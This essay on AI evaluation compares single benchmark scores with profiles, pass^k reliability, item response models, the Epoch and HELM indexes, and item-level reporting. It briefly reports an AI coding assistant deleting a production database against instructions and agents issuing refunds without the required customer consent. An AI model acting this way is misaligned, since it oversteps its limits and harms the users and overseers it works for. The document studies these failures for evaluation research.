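# Why single scores mislead in AI evaluation, and what is proposed instead

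## How AI systems are scored, and what one number leaves out

AI evaluation means testing what AI systems can do, how reliably they do it and what harm they might cause. Developers test systems during training and publish results at release. Customers use those results to compare products, and lawmakers have started to rely on them. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*). Most results reach the public as a single score, or scalar score, which is one number that summarizes a system's performance across many tasks, users or tests.

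A single score is easy to publish and rank. Critics object that two systems can have the same score and still differ in ways that matter a great deal to their users. Researchers disagree about how to address this.

### Benchmarks, ratings and indices

Most single scores come from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Analysts at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compare it to an exam in which every system faces the same questions, now and in the future. Each question or task is called an item, and the pass rate is the share of items on which a system's result counts as correct.

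The meaning of "correct" varies with the subject. A multiple-choice answer is correct if it matches the answer key. Matching works badly for code, because many different programs can do the same job. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) therefore introduced a set of hand-written programming problems and counted a program as correct if it passed unit tests, which are small automatic checks of what the program does.

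Another single score is the average user rating, which is the mean of the marks people give a system after using it. A composite index combines scores on several benchmarks into one number. The best-known example is probably the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, which described the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the index covers coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and work by agents, and its scale is fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

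An agent is an AI system that acts in steps, using tools such as databases, browsers or code. Its trajectory is the record of its messages, tool calls and observations during a task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the agent finishes. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

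*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used benchmark built around that distinction. A language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline, and the agent under test has database tools and a document of company rules. In one task, the customer wants to change a basic economy ticket. The rules don't allow this, so the agent has to refuse and offer to cancel and rebook instead. When the conversation ends, a program scores the agent 1 if the database matches the one correct final state and the agent's messages contained the required facts, and 0 otherwise.

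Language models produce somewhat different output each time they run, so one attempt per task is a thin basis for judgement. pass@k is the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in k attempts. It suits programming, where someone can test several candidate programs and keep whichever works. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k, the share of tasks solved in all k attempts, for jobs like customer service, where every customer expects the right result. If a system attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimates for that task are:

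pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n, and the benchmark's figure is the average over all tasks. If a task has four successes in five runs and k = 2, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 0.6. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 1. At k = 1, both measures equal the ordinary pass rate.

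### Two agents with the same score

Imagine a benchmark of 100 tasks and two agents that both pass 80% of them. Agent A always fails the same twenty tasks and passes the other eighty. Agent B has a one-in-five chance of failing each task. After one run, the two look alike. In a second run, A fails the same twenty tasks again, while B fails about twenty, only about four of which it also failed the first time.

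Over four runs, A solves the same eighty tasks every time, so its pass^4, the share of tasks solved in all four runs, is 0.80. B's chance of solving a task four times in a row is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.41. B ranks higher on pass@4, which requires only one success in four runs, because retries almost always help B but never help A with the twenty tasks it fails.

| | Pass rate | pass@4 | pass^4 |
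|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A (same fifth always fails) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Agent B (each task fails one time in five) | 0.80 | 0.998 | 0.41 |

Which agent is better depends on the job. A programmer who can check every attempt would prefer B. A shop would prefer A if its staff can handle the twenty kinds of request A always fails, because B's failures are unpredictable. *SEATauBench* (2026), an adaptation of τ-bench to Southeast Asian languages, separates consistency from skill by dividing pass^k by the ordinary pass rate. With k = 4, A scores 1 and B about 0.51.

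A's failures might be formatting slips, such as a date in the wrong layout, while B's are deleted files. Both would still have a pass rate of 80%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses this contrast to criticize plain accuracy as a measure. On some of its eighty passes, A might also have issued a refund without asking for the customer confirmation that the shop's rules require, and those runs would still count as passes.

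So the 80% figure omits which items fail, how much results vary between runs, how severe the failures are, and how the agent reached its results. All four omissions occur in evaluations of real systems.

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, examined the answers of 1,348 language models to 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Two versions of Llama 3 70B, OpenBuddy and Smaug, scored 64.97% and 64.85%, a gap of seven answers. OpenBuddy did better on adjective order and Smaug on logical deduction. Splitting the score by task shows such differences but can miss others within a task. Two variants of the smaller Mistral 7B were four answers apart on 250 questions about humorous edits to names, yet one led by about 30 percentage points where the correct option was A, and the other by about 35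 where it was C.

The classic figures on variation between runs are the ones Yao and colleagues published for GPT-4o in 2024. It solved about 61% of the retail tasks on one attempt, but only about 25% on all eight of eight attempts. On that stricter measure, an agent like A would still have scored 61%, while an agent like B would have scored about 2% (0.61 to the eighth power). GPT-4o was evidently reliable on some tasks and erratic on many others, yet all three agents would have the same single-attempt score of 61%. GPT-4o is long out of date, but Rabanser and colleagues found the same problem in 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Agents that could solve a task often failed to do so consistently.

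Many benchmarks don't show whether a system would get the same result again. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) notes that SWE-bench, which tests agents on real software issues, and WebArena, which tests them in a browser, score a single attempt per task. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study finding that at most ten of 24 well-known language model benchmarks ran repeated evaluations or reported statistical significance.

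Severity is harder to put into a formula. Rabanser and colleagues recall that Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Under pass-or-fail scoring, that counts as one failure, the same as a misplaced comma. In their own tests, most rule violations had low or moderate severity, so a rare disaster would hardly move an average. Aviation regulators avoid this problem by setting a separate target for catastrophic errors of one per billion flight hours.

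Yao and colleagues concede that an agent can reach the correct result on their benchmark, τ-bench, while breaking policy. For example, it might process a return without the customer's explicit consent and still leave the database in the correct state. Later researchers call this a corrupt success. Outcome grading can also err in the opposite direction. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, on which Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing because it found a loophole in the policy and got the customer a better deal than the answer key allowed.

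### The one-ability model

Behind the Epoch index, and behind a growing number of benchmark scores, stands a statistical tool from educational testing. An item response model predicts whether a system passes an item from the system's ability and the item's difficulty. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, use a common version:

P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

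Here θ is the system's ability, one number for the whole system. The item's difficulty, b, is on the same scale, and a system whose ability equals the difficulty passes the item half the time. The item's discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of passing increases as ability rises past the item's difficulty. The function σ turns any number into a probability.

If a = 1, a system one unit above an item's difficulty has a 73% chance of passing, and a system one unit below it has a 27% chance. If a = 3, the chances are 95% and 5%, so the item distinguishes between the two systems much better. If a is near zero, the item barely distinguishes between them, perhaps because its answer key is wrong. A fitting procedure estimates all these quantities together from the table of passes and failures. "Ability" need not mean skill. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues apply the model to safety benchmarks,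 where passing may mean refusing a harmful request.

Estimated abilities, unlike raw pass rates, stay on a common scale even when systems have answered different items. In that case, pass rates may differ only because one system had the easier set. The common scale lets Epoch AI combine benchmarks that different generations of models have taken, and *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) can choose different items for each model and still compare the results.

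As Luo and colleagues spell out, this approach makes the strong assumption that the system with the higher θ has the higher predicted chance of success on every item. Agents A and B violate it. A scores 100% on eighty tasks and 0% on the other twenty, while B scores 80% on both groups. No choice of θ, a and b reproduces that pattern. Models that give each system several abilities relax the assumption, and how far real AI systems require them is an empirical question.

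To check whether two scoring methods agree, researchers usually report a rank correlation, which measures how similarly the methods rank the same systems. It ranges from 1 for an identical order, through 0 for no relation, to −1 for a complete reversal.

*Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) finds a rank correlation of 0.857 between models' estimated ability and their raw accuracy on part of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions. The two rankings mostly agree, but a rank correlation is itself a single number, and a buyer can't tell from it whether the top two models changed places. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) similarly cautions that when items are ranked by difficulty, agreement in the overall order can hide large shifts in individual items.

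### An older complaint

Objections to the single score predate today's chatbots. In one of the most influential, *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, that classified faces as male or female. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, so that darker and lighter skin and both sexes were well represented. Overall accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%, but error rates were between 20.8% and 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

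Poor photographs were an obvious alternative explanation, since the European pictures tended to be sharper. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this using only the photographs from the South African parliament, where image quality was good and skin types varied. The same pattern appeared, and all the errors Microsoft's system made there were on darker-skinned women.

The overall figure also depended on whose faces were in the test. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark of the time, only 4.4% of the subjects were darker-skinned women. If Microsoft's program had the same error rate for each of the four subgroups on that mix of faces, its overall error rate would be about 2.2% instead of 6.3%.

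Other criticism concerned systems that gave right answers for bad reasons. The symbol of this problem is Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was reading the faces of the people who asked the questions, and he failed when he could not see them.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes AI systems whose excellent scores did not reveal how they achieved them. One was an image classifier. The researchers computed which pixels had driven its decisions, and for many horse pictures they were those of a source tag in the corner. About a fifth of the horse images in the dataset had such a tag. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from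 car to horse. Another system played a pinball video game better than human players. It ignored the flippers and kept nudging the table, which would soon have ended the game on a real machine.

Language models had the same weakness. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied a task in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that models were answering yes whenever all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. That shortcut gave the right answer in 2,158 cases in the standard training data and the wrong one in 261, so a model would lose little accuracy by using it. They then wrote items on which such shortcuts fail, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" followed by "The doctor paid the actor". Four models with high scores on the standard test mostly got less than 10% of these items right, while guessing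 would give 50%.

The face classifiers and the sentence models both kept high scores because the usual data contained few of the cases that would have exposed their faults. Criticism of benchmarks has grown quickly since. Eriksson and colleagues collected about 100 publications on the subject from 2014 to 2024, more than half of them from 2023 or later.

Critics and defenders of single scores now hold roughly four positions. Some, such as Epoch AI, would keep the single score but build it better, because people need to compare systems across many tests and over years. Others would publish a profile, which reports several measurements of a system separately, as Stanford University's HELM project does. Advocates of process-level evaluation would grade how an agent reached its result as well as the result itself. Still others hold that evaluators must establish construct validity, the degree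 to which a test measures what it is said to measure, before anyone can interpret a single score or a profile.

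## The case for a single score

Defenders of the single score mostly accept that it leaves things out. Their case starts with how quickly individual benchmarks stop being useful. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and the test no longer separates them. This leaves no suitable test for comparing this year's models with those of 2023, because tests hard enough to separate the new models are too hard for the old ones.

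### How the Epoch index joins different tests

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues started from 1,324 scores that 179 models had earned on 38 benchmarks. A full table would have 6,802 cells, so about four-fifths of theirs was empty. They dealt with the gaps by using a relative of the item response model that treats a whole benchmark as if it were one item:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

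C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which corresponds to discrimination for a single item.

An invented example, in which every slope is 0.1, shows how the joining works. Model P scores 50% on a newer test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. P also scores 88% on an old test, which puts it 20 points above that test's difficulty, since σ(0.1 × 20) is 0.88. The newer test is therefore 20 points harder than the old one. Model Q scores 88% on the newer test and 50% on a third test, so Q's capability and the third test's difficulty are both 20 points above P's capability. Model R took only the third test and scored 73%, which puts it 10 points above that test's difficulty. R is therefore 30 points above P, although the two have no test in common.

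Real scores never fit together this neatly, so the actual calculation estimates all capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, choosing the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the observed ones. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty but different slopes, WeirdML (0.08) and ARC-AGI (0.21). As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore much better at separating models near its own level, but worse at separating models far above or below it, because they all score close to 100% or 0%.

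The scores don't determine the zero point or the size of a unit. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one old benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero. The public index uses two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, to set both the zero point and the unit size.

The index has grown since the paper. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models, along with several corrections to the raw scores. One correction accounts for guessing. On a multiple-choice test with four options, where guessing earns 25%, a raw score of 70% becomes 60%. Another accounts for faulty questions. The first version of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, had an error rate of 43% in its first three tiers, so a perfect model could reach only 57%, and a raw score of 50% becomes 88%. If a model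 has results at several settings, for instance with more or less time to reason, Epoch AI keeps the highest. The index therefore shows each model's best performance, which is better than what a customer gets from a cheaper setting.

Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 in the November 11, 2026 issue of its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. The previous leader, GPT-6 Astra, had 169. The new record is 24 points above GPT-5, which was released fifteen months earlier, a larger gap than the 20 points between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It is also somewhat ahead of the trend Epoch AI had found, in which the best score rose by 14 points a year from September 2024. At that rate, the best score would have risen by about 17 or 18 points in fifteen months.

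The current method also gives each model a range of plausible values, which a bare pass rate does not. In Epoch AI's figures from summer 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, with an interval from 159.0 to 164.9. The scores differ by less than one point and each interval is about six points wide, so the difference is a poor reason to prefer either model.

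### The Artificial Analysis index and METR's time horizon

The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses a more conventional method, running the tests itself and combining the results into its Intelligence Index. In June 2026 the index covered ten evaluations, including a test of office work, a test of coding agents, one that penalizes made-up facts, and Humanity's Last Exam. Claude Fable 5 led with 64.9 points, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*.

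The firm also publishes narrower indexes for single professions, such as law or finance. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* weights each ability in these indexes by how often it comes up in the field's real tasks, using a taxonomy of work activities. These weights depend on a view of what the work consists of, whereas Epoch derives its weights from the pattern of scores. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, results on harder benchmarks are more informative about general capability, and the statistical model infers each benchmark's difficulty from overlapping results.

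Scores on an index with a fixed formula become hard to compare over time when its component tests change. In September 2026 the newsletter Latent Space listed Claude Fable 5 at 62 on the Intelligence Index, down from 64.9 in June. The model had not become worse, so the fall is probably because Artificial Analysis was by then reporting newer versions of several tests. Epoch's method handles such changes better because it can treat the old and new versions of a test as two benchmarks, each with its own difficulty.

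METR, a research organization that tests AI agents, expresses its single score in a unit everyone knows. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it, that a model completes half the time. METR has people do the tasks and records their times, then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the model's time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. This is the item response model again, with the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty. If a model has a horizon of four hours, β is 1 and the logarithm is base 2, the model should succeed on 88% of one-hour tasks, which are two doublings shorter than the horizon, and on 12% of sixteen-hour tasks, which are two doublings longer. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself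 takes.

In November 2026 METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. A horizon in hours is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, which is measured by β. If a second model also has a four-hour horizon but a β of 0.5, it should succeed on only 73% of the one-hour tasks, a difference that someone who wanted an agent for short jobs would notice.

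### Trends, noise and missing results

A common scale seems hardest to replace when comparing models over long periods. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT-2 was far better than the original GPT, yet both would score 0% on FrontierMath. A single scale let them test whether progress had sped up. They estimated that the yearly gain of the best models rose in April 2024 from 0.35 to 0.69 units on that scale. METR's data had suggested a similar change, with the doubling time of the time horizon falling from seven months to four.

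The agreement is suggestive, but Ho and colleagues' detector is rough. On simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time on average. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the two measures may share a flaw. People build benchmarks with current models in mind, so a common artefact could have produced the same bend in both.

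Ho and colleagues also tested whether their combined score could predict results outside the data used to produce it. They fitted a line from estimated capability to the logarithm of METR's time horizon on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest, where it accounted for 85% of the variation (an R² of 0.85). Only 18 of the 38 individual benchmarks had enough models in common with METR for the same test, and their median R² was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, did worse than guessing the average would have, even though METR's tasks are largely software. A few benchmarks beat the combined score, but on 13 models or fewer.

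This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the index. It shows that the combined score carries information that most of the individual benchmarks lack. It doesn't show that capability is a single thing. Researchers also can't simply repeat the test on newer models, because Epoch AI now includes METR's time horizons among the benchmarks in the index.

Part of the advantage of a single score is that averaging reduces random error. If ten tests each have a random error of five points, and the errors are independent, their average has an error of 5/√10, or about 1.6 points. Averaging helps less when the tests share a bias. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, perhaps because a developer trained its model on material resembling all ten tests, the error of the average is about 3 points, and adding more such tests will never bring it below 2.7.

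The handling of missing results may matter more in practice. The Epoch model accounts for the difficulty of the tests each AI model took, and it gives a wider interval when there are fewer results. Epoch AI gives Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, for example, an estimate of 143.8 with an interval from 140.5 to 157.8.

Some research questions would be hard to answer without such a scale. *Frontier Lag* measured how far the models tested in academic papers lag behind the best available model. The papers came from medicine, law, coding and other fields and tested many different models, so comparing them required a common scale. On the Epoch scale, *Frontier Lag* found a median gap of 10.45 points across 12,668 papers, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap shrank to 3.52 points in the 746 papers that stated when they had run their tests, so its size is uncertain.

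### Putting the options in order

A company choosing a model has to rank its options, and a regulator who sets a threshold has to decide who is above it. Both have to combine whatever measurements they use into a single judgment. Defenders of the single score would rather combine them by a published rule than leave each buyer to weigh them privately.

A single score also lets buyers weigh quality against price. According to The Decoder, in June 2026 Claude Fable 5 cost twice as much per token as Claude Opus 4.8 and scored 5.7% higher on the Intelligence Index. A buyer can at least begin to judge whether that improvement is worth the higher price. With ten separate differences, some of them negative, the buyer would first have to decide how much each one matters.

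Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* suggests that defenders and critics of benchmarks often argue about different uses of them. Defenders want a compass, which shows which of two methods is better. Critics attack the benchmark as a certificate, which guarantees that a system has reached a certain level. A test can rank systems correctly but misstate the level they have reached. The essay adds that even the ranking needs supporting evidence, because a wrong ranking can misdirect a whole field.

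The computer scientist Moritz Hardt considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, and wants to know why they have driven progress anyway, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). His book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), describes why this progress is puzzling. Statistics textbooks recommend locking test data away so that nobody can adapt a method to it, but machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet and competed over it for years. Hardt, who calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", thinks this succeeded even though the textbooks imply it should have failed.

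The standard example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures. In 2012 a neural network beat the other entrants by a wide margin, and much of the field changed direction. According to Quanta, a US defence agency's 1987 speech benchmark had earlier contributed to a loss of funding by showing that the AI methods of the day did no better than simple statistics.

Hardt acknowledges that leaderboards have flaws. The abstract of his book lists gaming, models that exploit quirks of the data, and poor transfer from tests to the real world. It also cites Goodhart's law, which says that competitive pressure on a measure tends to spoil it. His invited talk, *The emerging science of benchmarks* (Hardt, 2024), examined whether rankings hold outside the test that produced them and what multi-task benchmarks can offer. His position supports a modest case for single scores, that competition over a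 shared number has pushed a field forward even when the number was a flawed measure, but it gives a hospital or a bank much less reason to trust a particular score.

### Choosing the flattering number

Advocates of publishing many scores can overlook that somebody will choose which ones to quote, and the chosen score can mislead even if every score is accurate. Suppose a developer compares its model with an equally good rival on twenty tests, and chance alone produces a difference on each test with a standard deviation of two points. The largest difference in the developer's favour will average about 3.7 points.

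OpenAI's launch of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 shows how much a comparison between models can depend on the test and how it is run. The company reported that Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra ran at its "xhigh" reasoning setting and Fable at its maximum, which inflates Fable's cost. It also reports that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine on which a fallback model took over. The blogger Zvi noted in *AI #195* that on broader indexes Astra had no lead, matching Fable on the Epoch index and scoring three points lower on Artificial Analysis.

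OpenAI's figure may still be correct, and Astra may well be better at that kind of work. But a reader who sees only the chart OpenAI chose can't tell how typical the result is. An index run by someone else gives the reader a way to check.

The check also involves choices. Zvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, says that Fable leads on Artificial Analysis only at its maximum setting. One step down, the leading models are tied at 62. OpenAI's launch charts also included the Intelligence Index, so a composite can become one more result that a company chooses whether to report. The protection seems to come from having an outsider fix the formula before the results are in. A table of twenty numbers from a fixed list of tests would offer some of the same protection, although a company could still quote only the results that favor it.

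Some of the scores in Epoch AI's own data come from developers' reports, and Epoch AI acknowledges in its FAQ that these may be cherry-picked. To reduce this bias, it runs its own evaluations and collects results from independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether or not they are favorable.

### The limits that index makers admit

The people who build these indexes are fairly open about their flaws. Ho and colleagues write that a single number "of course" can't capture what models can do, and that they chose it for simplicity. They call the work an early attempt in Epoch AI's summary of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

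A single score is most obviously misleading for specialist models, since a model that is excellent in one field and ordinary elsewhere may get a low score, as the FAQ acknowledges. Leading models show a milder form of this unevenness. In the paper's data, Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

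Epoch AI publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. In *Domain-specific ECI*, a model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics as a typical model scoring 160 overall, but less well on other things. Because the scores are scaled so that every field advances at the same overall pace, they can't show whether models are improving faster at mathematics than at coding. Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks for cybersecurity because the general index contained almost none. A high general score is therefore at best indirect evidence of a model's cybersecurity ability, which is among the abilities that most worry governments.

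The scale also has other limits. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* describes an attempt to place people on it. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the reverse. No single index can reproduce both orders of difficulty. What counts as one benchmark is also somewhat arbitrary. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that if Epoch AI split a test into two similar halves, the test would in effect count double, even though no answers had changed.

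Developers can also train for high scores on popular benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do so more aggressively than makers of closed models. If that is right, the index understates how far open-weight models are behind closed ones. An index maker can replace tests that are no longer useful, but good replacements are scarce. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that the industry knows much better how to raise scores than how to create meaningful tests at the frontier.

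Epoch AI has also tested six models on real tasks from its own work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard it expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its index.

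## The case for reporting several measurements side by side

Epoch AI's separate scores for mathematics and cybersecurity give only a partial profile of a model, because they all measure how often it gets a task right. Advocates of fuller profiles also want to know whether a model's confidence is justified, whether it copes with badly typed questions, and whether it works equally well for speakers of different dialects.

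### HELM's seven metrics

HELM, released by Stanford in November 2022, is probably the best-known profile. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) tested 30 models in 16 core scenarios, such as answering questions, summarizing news and detecting toxic comments. It aimed to measure seven things in each scenario, namely accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Calibration is how closely the probabilities a model gives its answers match how often those answers are right. Robustness and fairness are both accuracy after the input is changed, for example by adding typos for robustness or switching dialect for fairness. Bias includes how evenly the model's text represents men and women. The team measured 98 of the 112 combinations of scenario and metric.

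Earlier benchmarks mostly reported accuracy and left toxicity or bias to separate datasets. Liang and colleagues designed HELM to measure every metric in the same setting, so that trade-offs would be visible where they mattered. They also wanted results that could be compared across models. Before HELM, the average model had been tested on only 17.9% of the core scenarios, and some prominent models had no test in common. HELM raised the figure to 96%, using about $38,000 in fees for commercial models and 19,500 hours of GPU time for open ones.

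Accuracy, robustness and fairness were very closely correlated. Liang and colleagues attribute this partly to how they defined robustness and fairness, which they scored as accuracy on the worst of several versions of each question. A model that knows few of the answers can't do well on that measure. There were still large exceptions. TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, was the third most accurate on a set of questions about stories, with 72.6%, but fell to 38.9% when the researchers altered the inputs.

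The relationship between accuracy and calibration differed from test to test. More accurate models were better calibrated on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test of elementary science, but worse calibrated on HellaSwag, a similar test of common sense. Both correlations were above 0.8 in magnitude. The two best models on HellaSwag got about 81% of the items right, yet their stated probabilities were off by about 29 and 34 percentage points on average. Anyone who used those probabilities to decide which answers to check would have been badly misled.

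The models' rankings also differed between measures of harm. T0++ was the most toxic of the 30 models but one of the three least gender-biased. OpenAI's davinci was among the four most gender-biased but was one of the less toxic models. A combined harm score would have let each model's good result offset its bad one.

Reporting several measurements side by side doesn't remove the uncertainty in each one. HELM's results show that a model's score on a multiple-choice test can depend on how the questions are presented. On OpenBookQA, Meta's OPT scored 58.6% and an early Anthropic model 55.8% when the researchers presented each option separately and adjusted for how likely its wording was in general. When the models saw all the options together, as in a school exam, OPT scored 30.9% and Anthropic's model 69.6%.

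### What became of HELM

Within about a year, Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) cut the profile down in *HELM Lite*, calling the original "quite heavyweight". They dropped the altered inputs because the simple robustness and fairness scores had closely followed accuracy, and calibration because outsiders could no longer get probabilities from many newer models. The new version covered only capabilities and left safety to a separate benchmark.

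The first of these cuts is easier to defend than the second, because measuring two things adds little when their results nearly always agree. Still, that correlation was found in models from 2022, and later models might not have shown it. Calibration was dropped because companies stopped releasing the data, not because anyone had found it redundant. Any profile that depends on the cooperation of the firms it evaluates has this weakness.

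*HELM Capabilities* (Xu, Mai and Liang, 2025) ranked 22 models by their mean score on five tests. Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with 0.679, just ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 0.674. Gemini ranked first mainly because of its score on a test of olympiad mathematics. Claude scored highest on general knowledge and graduate-level science, Palmyra-X-004 on following instructions, and DeepSeek v3 on dialogue. The HELM project had set out to show more than accuracy, but it now ranked models by a single score. Readers could still open the individual results and the prompts.

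HELM went into maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, and its leaderboards will get no new evaluations, according to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*. The method has continued to some extent beyond the main leaderboard, and Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* lists versions for image generators, audio models and medical tasks.

### Publishing the result of every item

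The people who choose a profile's metrics also decide which questions its readers can answer. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, *Science*, 2023) proposed that evaluators avoid this problem by publishing a system's result on every item, so that others can calculate whatever breakdown they need.

An AI system for breast cancer screening did better overall than six human radiologists, but an item-by-item comparison showed that it had missed several cancers that all six had found. The researchers who built it could not easily explain why. A hospital that saw only the overall result might replace its radiologists, while the breakdown would give it a reason to use them alongside the system.

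Burnell and colleagues also object that an average contains decisions nobody has defended. BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, counts a task about understanding sports as heavily as one about causal reasoning. They made four recommendations:

- Break results down by the features of a task that are likely to affect performance, and explain any averaging.
- Design benchmarks so that those features vary systematically, and label each item with them.
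- Release every recorded result for every system on every item.
- Release the items themselves, with their labels.

The first recommendation has a statistical drawback, which Burnell and colleagues acknowledge. If a system passes 80% of 1,000 items, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, but at the same pass rate on a slice of 25 items, it is 8 points. Someone who tests twenty such slices at the usual 5% significance threshold should expect to find about one apparent weakness that is due to chance. Burnell and colleagues suggest using larger and more varied benchmarks, correcting for multiple comparisons, and choosing the features before seeing the results.

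At the time, they cited an analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. The reasons they gave were that cleaning and documenting the data is extra work with little reward, and that some researchers fear others will find flaws in their systems or publish the next result first. As an example of full reporting, they pointed to HELM, which had released all its prompts and answers.

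Three years later, the proposal has more tools to support it but is still not generally accepted. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes item-level data as still rarely shared. It introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models. It also addresses the concern that published items will leak into the training data of later models, and considers this risk manageable compared with the harm of relying on tests that nobody can check.

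In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) created a shared file format and a public repository, which by May 2026 covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The format makes item-level results optional, because requiring them would have excluded most existing results. To show why the details of a test run matter, they cite Meta's LLaMA 65B, which has published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on the knowledge test MMLU because different software ran the test.

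*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) used that repository to check about 100,000 reported results. It found that 96.5% of the entries lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organizations had reported the same measurement, their figures differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold about half the time. Most readers therefore still have to take a reported score at face value, which is the problem Burnell and colleagues complained about.

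Item-level data are useful where they exist. Luo and colleagues needed them to find that their two Mistral variants had opposite strengths.

### Twelve measures of reliability

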